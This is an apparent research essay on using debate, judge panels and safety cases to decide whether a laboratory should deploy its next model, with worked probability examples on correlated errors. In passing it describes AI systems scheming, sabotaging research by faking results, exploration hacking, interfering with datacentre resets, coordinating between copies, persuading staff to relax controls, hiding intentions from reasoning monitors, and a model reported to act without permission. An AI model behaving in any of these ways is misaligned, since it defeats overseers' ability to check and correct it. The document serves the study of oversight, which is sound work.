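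*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) suggests how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of combining judges. The study tested 16 small language models as judges of whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct, then formed every possible panel of three from the five best. Majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points once accuracy had reached about 89%. Three independent judges at 89% would have been right about 97% of the time, so these models must have misjudged largely the same answers. The five best judges came from only two model families, which may be part of the reason. Mistakes in the answer key could also have contributed, since they would make every judge seem wrong on the same questions.

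Copies of one model are an extreme case. Seven copies may give slightly different answers, but they have the same systematic errors, so a panel of them is useful mainly for reducing random variation. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about research by AI agents that share weights, training data and training processes.

### How a panel can make weak points worse

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if independent judges are each more likely to be wrong than right, a larger panel is wrong more often. Judges with good average accuracy can still be in this position on some questions.

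Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a common misconception misleads them. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall. A panel of seven, voting independently on each question, is right about 71% of the time overall, but only 3% of the time on the misleading fifth. A debater who can steer the dispute to one of those questions would get a wrong verdict from a single judge 80% of the time and from the panel 97% of the time. Testing the panel on randomly chosen questions would not reveal this weakness.

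In principle, a panel does protect against steering if the judges have different weak points. In the original example, suppose each of seven judges gets ten of the 1,000 leaf questions wrong, with each judge's errors scattered independently. There is only about a 1 in 3,000 chance that even one leaf would mislead a majority of the judges. If all seven judges have the same ten weak points, the debater can still exploit all ten.

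Very different people may all be swayed by how an argument is presented. If this lowered each judge's accuracy from 60% to 51.4%, a drop equal to the shift Liu and colleagues measured, a panel of seven independent judges would be right only about 53% of the time. Adding judges who respond the same way cannot remove this effect, so the debate itself has to reduce it.

Requiring more votes for approval helps against leniency. Seven judges as lenient as the one described earlier, voting independently, would approve about 98% of sound plans and half of the unsound ones by simple majority. If approval takes six votes out of seven, they approve 69% of sound plans and only 6% of unsound ones. But if the judges all give the same answer in half of the cases and vote independently in the rest, they approve 28% of unsound plans under the same rule. A demanding voting rule can look much safer than it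 is, so the laboratory should estimate how much the judges' errors overlap before relying on one.

### Are alignment researchers independent enough?

Alignment researchers, who seem the obvious choice for a panel, have many reasons to make the same mistakes. They read the same papers and use the same alignment proxies. Some have worked together for years or trained one another. Several may work for the company whose plan they are judging, and so share an interest in its success.

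They can make the same errors even though they disagree in public, including about how well aligned current models are. For example, two researchers might take opposite views of Plan A while both assume that a small model trained to deceive is a good substitute for a large model that learned to deceive on its own. If that assumption is wrong, both will give the wrong answer to the leaf question that depends on it, and the debater for Plan A can steer the dispute to that question.

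Similar backgrounds don't by themselves show that ρ is high for these researchers, because shared training also gives people correct knowledge, which reduces errors. The experiments with human judges used non-experts, so they provide no estimate of ρ for alignment researchers. A cautious laboratory would still assume that seven researchers from one organisation count as far fewer than seven independent judges until it has measured how much their errors overlap.

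A more varied panel might include a statistician, a security engineer who breaks into systems, a psychologist who designs tests, and a researcher from another organisation who has criticised the plan. They would probably notice different flaws. The statistician might spot overlapping benchmarks, while the psychologist might ask whether the test measures honesty or just familiarity with tests. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways. That is a reason to draw judges from several professions, since none has had long to develop good instincts about such failures.

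Some evidence suggests that variety among judges helps, though it comes from panels of language models. Carro and colleagues tested mixed panels of seven, which gained from discussion. Judges in the minority on these panels abandoned a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a correct one 11.1% of the time. In panels of seven copies of one model, they abandoned a wrong answer 8.6% of the time and a correct one 16.5% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the mix of assigned backgrounds made the difference. It also didn't test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement that would suit a laboratory best.

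A more varied panel has less expertise. A security engineer, for example, may not know enough about training to judge whether a result on small models will carry over to a larger one. Suppose that seven alignment researchers are each right 70% of the time, and that they answer alike on half of the questions and independently on the rest. Their majority would be right about 79% of the time. Seven more varied judges who are each right 65% of the time, and answer alike on only a tenth of the questions, would also have a majority that is right about 79% of the time. If the varied judges were each right only 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 70% of the time. In this example, variety makes up for a loss of about five points in individual accuracy, but not ten.

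The balance will differ between leaf questions. Experts have a large advantage on questions that require technical knowledge, such as whether a training script does what it was meant to do, and outsiders would mostly add noise. Experts have less of an advantage on whether a benchmark covers the kinds of deception that matter, or how far a result on today's models applies to the next one. On such hard-to-supervise questions, the laboratory loses less expertise if it chooses a varied panel, and it has more reason to worry about a mistake that all the experts share.

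Outsiders will need some background before they can judge these questions. If the laboratory's own researchers provide all of it, they may pass on the assumption the outsiders were brought in to question. It would be safer to have each debater prepare a briefing for the other to correct, and to have the judges write down their doubts before they hear what the researchers think.

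## Combine the verdicts into a decision about the plan

After the debates, the laboratory has a verdict on each leaf question but no decision about the plan. The debater for Plan A may have won on eight questions and lost on one. Somebody has to combine the nine verdicts into an overall safety assessment and decide whether it is good enough to go ahead.

A safety case sets out this step in writing. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for a system that developers train through debate. A laboratory holding a single debate over Plan A is doing something different, but the sketch shows how much else must be true before success in debate can justify using a system.

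### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send the second copy a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. Each run replaces one to two weeks of human work. Researchers don't ask questions that call for value judgements. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results.

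The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. To defend it, a developer has to support four other claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the system is in use.
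4. With so few wrong answers, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a debater deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

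A commenter on UK AISI's online version thought this requirement contained most of the alignment problem. A complete guarantee would mean that the AI reveals anything it knows that people could verify, even a password that nobody could guess. Getting an AI to do that may be no easier than aligning it. UK AISI hopes developers can look for missed reward without first defining scheming, which makes the problem clearer but not necessarily easier.

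The second claim needs a substitute for an answer key. Buhl and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary complete debate, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and human judges answer every leaf question. The developer must show that the trained system gives nearly the same answers as the complete debate, but obfuscated arguments could make the answers differ. The developer must also show that the complete debate is usually right, which it might not be, since some knowledge can't be set out step by step. The complete debate's conclusions must also be stable, and Buhl and colleagues give no evidence that they are.

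The third claim relies on continued training. Debaters argue over every answer and action while the system is in use, and developers regularly retrain it on the results.

### Why the stakes have to be low

Continued training corrects mistakes only after they happen, so no small number of mistakes can be allowed to do serious harm. Let L be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the next retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε the error rate that remains after training. Up to a constant factor, Buhl and colleagues' limit on the total loss is

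L × k × √T + L × ε × T

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

L × k / √T + L × ε

Only the first part shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If L is a catastrophe, even a very small ε is too large.

The fourth claim also depends on how many bad actions the agent would need for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, an average of ten (1%) are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But the average would also be ten if four runs in five were flawless and the fifth contained 50 bad actions. The developer therefore has to know how common errors are and whether they are concentrated in a few runs.

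Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. In the comments, one of them agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, especially because the company might not keep to the arrangement, for example if the agent persuaded people to relax it.

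They also say the claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. Releasing the next model under Plan A is one decision that could do great harm, so the sketch doesn't support it. The sketch comes closer to supporting a smaller version of Plan A, in which the next model only does research in an offline datacentre.

### Where the sketch takes good judgement as given

One of Buhl and colleagues' assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judges, or the model that imitates them during training, reward correct answers reliably enough. The concern is systematic error. The developer could test judges in trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable, either. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

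The assumption belongs to the second claim, but the other claims depend on it too. A guarantee that the debaters have found the most rewarding strategies helps little if the judges reward the wrong ones. The same kind of judgement guides the retraining in the third claim. For the fourth, the company debates each finished research paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time, but repeating the debate won't catch an error that the judges always miss.

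Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They hope to combine it with others, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and studies of its internals, so that the whole case can be decent even if each argument has flaws. Three arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing will all fail 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if the same mistake is what breaks all of them.

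### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment should be calibrated, meaning that if a laboratory gave each of 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them would be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues use "overall safety assessment" for any such estimate, whether it comes from a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. They note that early assessments might even rely on surveys of research staff. If the next model will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people can evaluate that research.

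The evidence may mislead even if every piece is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be uninformative.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each paper has a 0.8 chance of reporting a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 0.4 chance if it is. Before reading them, the laboratory considers scheming as likely as not. Each reassuring result doubles the odds that the model isn't scheming, so if the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring,

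odds against scheming = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

chance of scheming = 1 / 1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and each paper has a 0.8 chance of being reassuring either way. The chance of ten reassuring papers is then

if the model is not scheming: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074

if the model is scheming: 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216

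In the second line, the first term covers the 80% chance that the assumption is true, and the second covers the 20% chance that it is false. Starting from even odds,

chance of scheming = 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074) ≈ 17%

More papers of the same kind barely help:

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
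| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 16.7% |

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, in which case further papers would probably be reassuring anyway. The ten results raise the chance that it is false from 20% to 33%, because tests that can't detect scheming are more likely to produce a run of reassuring results.

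The difference can reverse the decision. If releasing a scheming model would be 100 times as bad as waiting, the laboratory should go ahead only when the chance that the model is scheming is below 1%. It would therefore choose Plan A if it treated the papers as independent and Plan B if it noticed the shared assumption.

### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlated uncertainty. The first is the research agents, which may share weights, architecture and training data. If developers trained them against the same reward model, they will also have learned its biases. The second is the human reviewers, who may all overlook the same kind of mistake. The third is the research process, because papers often share methods, concepts and assumptions. Using AI systems adds to the first source and produces so many papers that the connections between them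 are harder to find.

Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to study a model's internals. A reviewer who compares papers two at a time will miss others. If you toss two fair coins and record whether they matched as a third result, any two of the three results are independent, but any two also determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers in a group can depend on one another in this way.

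The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If the next model learns to do it, all of those papers fail together.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of tests that shared a blind spot. It reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and later restored limited access. Passing the earlier evaluations, however many there were, gave little reason to expect that the model would avoid these failures.

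### Why debates over single claims miss the problem

Suppose the debater for Plan B challenges the sixth of the ten papers. The judge checks the experiment and finds that the researchers ran it properly and that their conclusion follows if the persona selection model is right. The judge would find the same for the other nine. All ten verdicts would be correct, but the laboratory couldn't learn from any of them that the ten conclusions could all be wrong if the model is wrong. If the debate follows only one branch of the argument, the judge may never see the other nine papers.

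Bowkis and colleagues attribute this weakness to how debate combines the parts of a claim. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every part is true. Correlated errors do little harm to such an argument. If it needs ten parts and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is at least 90% however the errors are related. But a safety assessment also relies on some evidence to make up for the weaknesses of other evidence, which fails if both have the same weaknesses.

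Prover-estimator debate partly allows for this, because Bob also estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together. But this only works if Bob knows they are connected. Irving, who helped design that protocol, also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which still treats the problem as unsolved.

A debate about the shared assumption could help more. The debater for Plan B could argue that all ten papers depend on the persona selection model, and that if this theory were wrong, a scheming model would pass every test. The judge can check the first claim by reading the papers. Researchers can partly test the second by training a small model to scheme in a way the theory doesn't allow for and seeing whether the tests catch it. The judge still has to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, and that estimate is hard to supervise.

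If the debate and the new experiments justified lowering that figure from 20% to 5%, the chance of scheming would fall from 17% to 4.8%. The judge would have to be more than 99% sure of the assumption to get that chance below 1%, and few theories about how language models work deserve that much confidence.

The debaters can only argue about assumptions that at least one of them notices. If both are copies of the model that wrote the papers, neither may think to question the theory. The person running the debate can make this oversight less likely by holding a separate round on the evidence as a whole, in which the debater for Plan B looks for the one mistake that would undermine the most papers. A debater built on another company's model might be better suited to this round.

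One commenter on UK AISI's post doubted that debate could settle a question such as whether to deploy the next version of an AI system. The answer depends on how a complicated world, including the system itself, will develop, and the commenter couldn't see how a debate would come close to proving it. That is a good reason not to treat the verdict as a proof. An overall safety assessment needs only a calibrated probability, but a laboratory would struggle to show that its probability is calibrated with so few past cases to check it against.

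### Map the connections

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineering researchers have proposed for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network is a diagram with a point for each uncertain claim and an arrow wherever one claim affects the probability of another. In the ten-paper example, "the model is scheming" and "the assumption is true" would each have an arrow to all ten results. Each result needs four probabilities, one for each combination of the two claims being true or false. Three are 0.8 and one is 0.4, which gives the answer of 17%.

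*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a related calculation and applies it to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The calculation starts with probabilities for the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, and works up to a probability for the top claim. Each assumption appears only once in a network, which makes it easier to avoid counting one assumption as ten separate reasons for confidence.

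A network also gives the debaters something definite to argue about. The debater for Plan B could add a missing arrow or claim that the assumption has a 40% chance of being false. With that 40% and the other numbers unchanged, the chance of scheming would be about 29%, so everyone could see how much the dispute mattered.

But people still have to supply the probabilities, up to 64 of them for a result that depends on five shared assumptions and on whether the model is scheming. Most would be guesses, and a precise output could make them look more reliable than they are.

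A network also can't include a connection that nobody has noticed. The laboratory could add a point for "an unknown flaw that would make every test look reassuring". If it gave such a flaw a 10% chance, the chance of scheming could not fall below about 9%, however many reassuring results came in. The laboratory would have no data to check the 10% against. But leaving the point out would be worse, because that amounts to setting the chance at zero.

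### Run a few more informative studies

The laboratory has fewer connections to get wrong if it uses fewer pieces of evidence. It could ask an AI agent to choose the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's choice.

They propose instead that an agent regularly produce a few completely new studies that capture the findings of the larger body of research. They call this compactification. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to improve it. Human reviewers would have much less to read and could check each study more carefully.

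This is a promising way to summarise research, but it does less to address a shared assumption. A study scores well if it leads readers to the original conclusions, even if all ten papers are wrong for the same reason. Even a perfect test that relied on the assumption would leave the chance of scheming at about 17%.

The laboratory would learn more from a study that doesn't depend on the assumption. An eleventh paper of the same kind would lower the estimated chance of scheming from 16.72% to 16.69%, while an equally strong paper that didn't rely on the assumption would lower it to 9.1%. If the laboratory had instead based five of the original papers on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 20% chance of being false, ten reassuring results would have left the estimate at 4.8%.

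The laboratory can plan for this only if it starts the safety case before the research is finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas the established practice in safety-critical industries is to use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A laboratory that drafts its case for Plan A early can see that ten planned experiments share an assumption while it can still replace some of them.

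### Who makes the final judgement

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

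OpenAI's proposed guidelines have several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese-language news report. The managers in charge of the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. A veto is useful if one reviewer notices a problem that the others miss, but less useful if they all accept the same assumption. Each reviewer must also still work out how to turn ten papers into one probability.

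For later stages, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance. The company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review that judgement, and a board committee may oversee it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar arrangement, in which the advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership approves or rejects them.

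OpenAI expects its layers of protection to make up for one another's failures, so it faces the same problem as the reader of the ten papers. For example, its monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for unsafe behaviour. A model that left its real intentions out of that reasoning might look safe in alignment tests and also be harder for the monitors to catch.

OpenAI is sometimes willing to wait. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. But stopping a release is easier to justify than approving one, because one clearly bad result can be enough, so this case is weak evidence of how well the company would judge a model whose results were all reassuring. The blogger thezvi welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't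 sure that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

OpenAI has since proposed that companies not make this decision entirely on their own. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Shared measurements would make it harder for a company to lower its own standard under pressure from competitors. People would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and if every company used the same flawed measurement, they would all make the same mistake.

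## Test the procedure on questions with known answers

A laboratory that wants to use debate to decide about Plan A can first try the procedure on questions whose answers it already knows. Nobody can look up whether a future model will be safe, so the test has to use other questions that are difficult in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues propose getting the answers from experts, finished research, or deliberately planted errors.

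### Where the answers can come from

In one test, non-specialists judge debates on questions that are hard for them but easy for specialists, who supply the answers. For example, a statistician might see at once that an analysis doesn't support its conclusion, while a software engineer finds it convincing. The researchers measure how much more often the non-specialists are right with debate than without it. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, these judges have all the material but lack the skill to evaluate it, which is closer to the position of someone judging Plan A.

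A good result would show that debate can bring non-specialists closer to what specialists already believe. But if alignment researchers share a mistake, the answer key will contain it, and a procedure that leads judges to the same mistake will score well.

The answer can also come from an experiment whose results were published after the debaters' training data ends, so the debaters can't remember them. Researchers then compare the judge's verdict with what the experiment found. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with 1,585 examples from conference papers, each with at least one idea published after the base model's cutoff date. Researchers also have to turn off web search, as in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions in the natural sciences, or the debaters could find the paper. Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is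 more finished research to choose from when the debaters are weaker models with earlier cutoff dates.

Current models would bring some knowledge to these debates. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how each of 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another.

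A good result on one set of finished experiments may be weak evidence that debate would help with experiments of another kind. Because the answers are measured scores, this design can show whether debate helps people predict what an experiment will find, but not whether it helps them decide what the finding means for the next model.

In the planted-error test, one team hides mistakes in a collection of papers for reviewers on another team to find, and the list of those mistakes is the answer key. The researchers record the type and severity of the mistakes that reviewers miss. They should also count how often reviewers object to something sound, since a reviewer who objects to everything would find every mistake.

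Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Reviewers who miss planted mistakes will probably miss real ones of the same type, but reviewers who find them all may still miss mistakes the first team never thought of. It would help to include a mistake that reviewers can't find by reading any single paper, such as a false assumption shared by ten papers.

### When the original authors grade the work

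In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents' papers graded by people who had already spent months on the same questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

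The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had chosen poor data and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. One agent tested a few possible signals of changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. A debater who claims that a model never deceives because it passed a few tests makes the same mistake.

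The agents also asked for AI reviews of their drafts. Over fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. But it listed the serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. In a debate, a critic can likewise find the decisive flaw and still leave the judge unsure which objection is decisive. A laboratory could test whether it helps to make the critic choose the one objection it considers fatal.

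Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

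To test debate this way, a laboratory would need both sound and unsound papers. It could include the human-written originals and ask outside judges which papers are sound. Each expert review takes days, so the test would have to be small. Ordinary peer review takes less work, but it makes a poor answer key. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

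### A test for the Plan A dispute

One of the hardest leaf questions about Plan A is how far a result on a small model carries over to a larger one. The laboratory can test judges on smaller versions of this question. Its researchers apply 100 training methods to a small model and to one about four times larger, and keep the larger model's results secret. For each method, the judge sees the code, the logs and the small model's deception scores, then decides whether the larger model showed at least half of the small model's improvement.

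Each statement should be true for 50 of the methods and false for 50, so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same answer. The researchers may have to try more than 100 methods to find 50 of each. They should leave out results close to the dividing line, because another training run might put them on the other side. Bansal and colleagues found that many of their changes had effects so small that the direction of the effect might depend on how they had divided the data.

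The judges should be technically trained people who have not worked on these methods, and should include anyone who might later judge Plan A. They all get the same amount of time, and nobody learns the answers until the test is over.

| Condition | What the judge gets besides the code, logs and scores | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | 400 |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who argues for the true statement in half of the sessions | 400 |
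| Debate | Two debaters, with the true side speaking first in half of the sessions | 400 |

The number of verdicts depends on how small a gain the laboratory wants to detect. Suppose judges without help are right half of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs

verdicts per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

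Rounding up to 400 allows four verdicts on each question in each condition. If each judge answers ten questions, 120 judges could supply all 1,200 verdicts.

The formula treats the verdicts as independent, but they aren't quite. A good judge tends to do well on all ten questions, and judges all tend to get a misleading question wrong. The laboratory can remove most of this problem by giving each judge a mix of conditions and using every question in all three conditions. If debate helps a lot on some questions and does harm on others, the laboratory will also need more questions, because adding judges alone won't show how debate performs on questions outside the set.

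At half an hour per verdict, the test would take judges 600 hours. A smaller test, with 91 verdicts per condition, would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 20 points but would usually miss a gain of 10. The main debate group in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* was about that size. Its researchers had calculated that they needed at least 200 people across all conditions to detect a medium-sized effect.

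Before each debate, both debaters should privately say which statement they believe. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a test limited to questions on which two expert models disagreed when they answered separately, so that the disagreement was real. The laboratory should also keep questions on which its debaters agree, because they may both be wrong. If they are, one of them will have to argue for a true statement that it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models were more persuasive when their assigned side matched their earlier answers, though the questions were matters of opinion and the judge was a model.

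The laboratory should write down in advance which results would count against the procedure:

- Debate doesn't beat both of the other conditions. With 400 verdicts in each, the margin of error on a difference is about 7 points, so a smaller lead wouldn't be enough.
- Judges more often accept a false claim that the improvement carried over. This would count against debate even if overall accuracy rose, because it is the mistake that gets an unsafe plan approved.
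- Debate makes judges less accurate when both debaters believe the wrong statement.
- Judges become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Passing the test would not by itself justify relying on a verdict about Plan A. Judges who improve from 50% to 60% are still wrong four times in ten. The debaters also argue over fixed statements, so the laboratory needs a separate round in which they can choose the subclaims and try to steer the judge towards a mistake. And the 100 answers cannot reveal deception that only a much more capable model could carry out. The laboratory can repeat the test with a wider gap between the two models. If judges get worse as the gap grows, the laboratory has good reason to distrust their verdict on a model larger than any it has tested.

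### Check that people still understand the research

A procedure could pass this test while the laboratory's own researchers lose track of what their AI agents have done. The judge would then have nobody to ask whether the debaters had described an experiment correctly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors check for this. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what they did, why they did it and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to answer the auditors' questions. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows.

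The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the people responsible understand it. Repeated failures have heavier consequences, such as withdrawing systems already released. The laboratory must not punish individuals for a bad result, which should reduce the temptation to cram or cheat.

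A small number of random audits can detect widespread ignorance. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so the auditors would do better to look for warning signs.

The proposal also includes data on code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention, although a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. The audits have no record of real-world use, and the grading standards still need work.

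An audit tests whether people understand the work, but a team could explain an experiment perfectly and still believe the mistaken assumption behind it. Auditing the main experiments before the debate over Plan A would at least ensure that somebody can correct a debater who misdescribes them.

### Signs of an unreliable verdict

Even a procedure that does well on average will sometimes produce a bad verdict. The laboratory can look for four warning signs, though some have much better support than others.

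| Warning sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes when the speaking order changes | Experiments with model judges |
| Expert panels split | Repeated reviews of the same conference papers, but not of debates |
| Judges can't restate the losing case | No direct evidence |
| The result depends on one leaf question that needs judgement | A mathematical argument, but no experiment |

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues had models take turns debating 145 questions of ethics and opinion. The model judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing except one. The second speaker can answer the other side's latest argument, and nobody can reply to its last speech. The laboratory can't test for this advantage by swapping the speeches in the transcript, because the second speaker would then be answering arguments that hadn't been made yet. It can instead rerun the debate with the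 other side opening, or have both sides write each round at the same time and show the speeches to different judges in different orders. Since debates also vary by chance, it should try each order several times before attributing a different verdict to the order.

The disagreement between the NeurIPS committees shows how easily another panel might reach a different decision about the same research. When a panel splits, its verdict may depend on who its members were, though the majority may still be right.

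The test for Plan A could include a comprehension audit of the judges. Each judge would explain the losing side's best argument without notes or AI help, and the losing debater would say whether the account was fair. The results could show whether judges who fail the audit are wrong more often. Passing wouldn't prove much, since model judges in earlier experiments often summarised an objection without checking it.

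The laboratory can test whether the result depends on one leaf by reversing each leaf answer in turn and checking whether the overall result changes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* recommends being very suspicious of an argument that one piece of evidence could overturn if its steps rely on fuzzy human judgement. A crisp leaf is less of a problem because people can recheck it. The version of Plan A that needs all nine leaf answers always depends on single leaves in this way.

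### What to do about a doubtful verdict

The laboratory can often narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. Judges who disagree about whether the training method will make the next model safe may agree that it reduced deception in every model up to the largest one tested. This narrower claim could justify a trial in an offline datacentre, but not a general release.

Other disagreements call for an experiment. Judges may disagree about whether deception trained into a small model resembles deception that arises by itself. Researchers could then train other small models in ways that might produce deception without training for it directly, and see whether the method still works. AI predictions could help them choose between experiments but shouldn't replace them, because all five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large effects.

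Otherwise the laboratory should withhold the decision, which means holding back the next model or using it only under tight restrictions. Judges may be able to tell when this is necessary. In *SciPredict*, human experts correctly predicted about 80% of the outcomes they considered feasible to predict and 5% of those they considered infeasible. Alignment researchers may know their limits less well, but the laboratory should let judges answer "can't tell" and measure how often they use it wisely.

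The laboratory should also decide in advance how many times it may repeat the debate. If it can repeat the debate until Plan A wins, Plan A will probably win eventually, even if it is unsafe.
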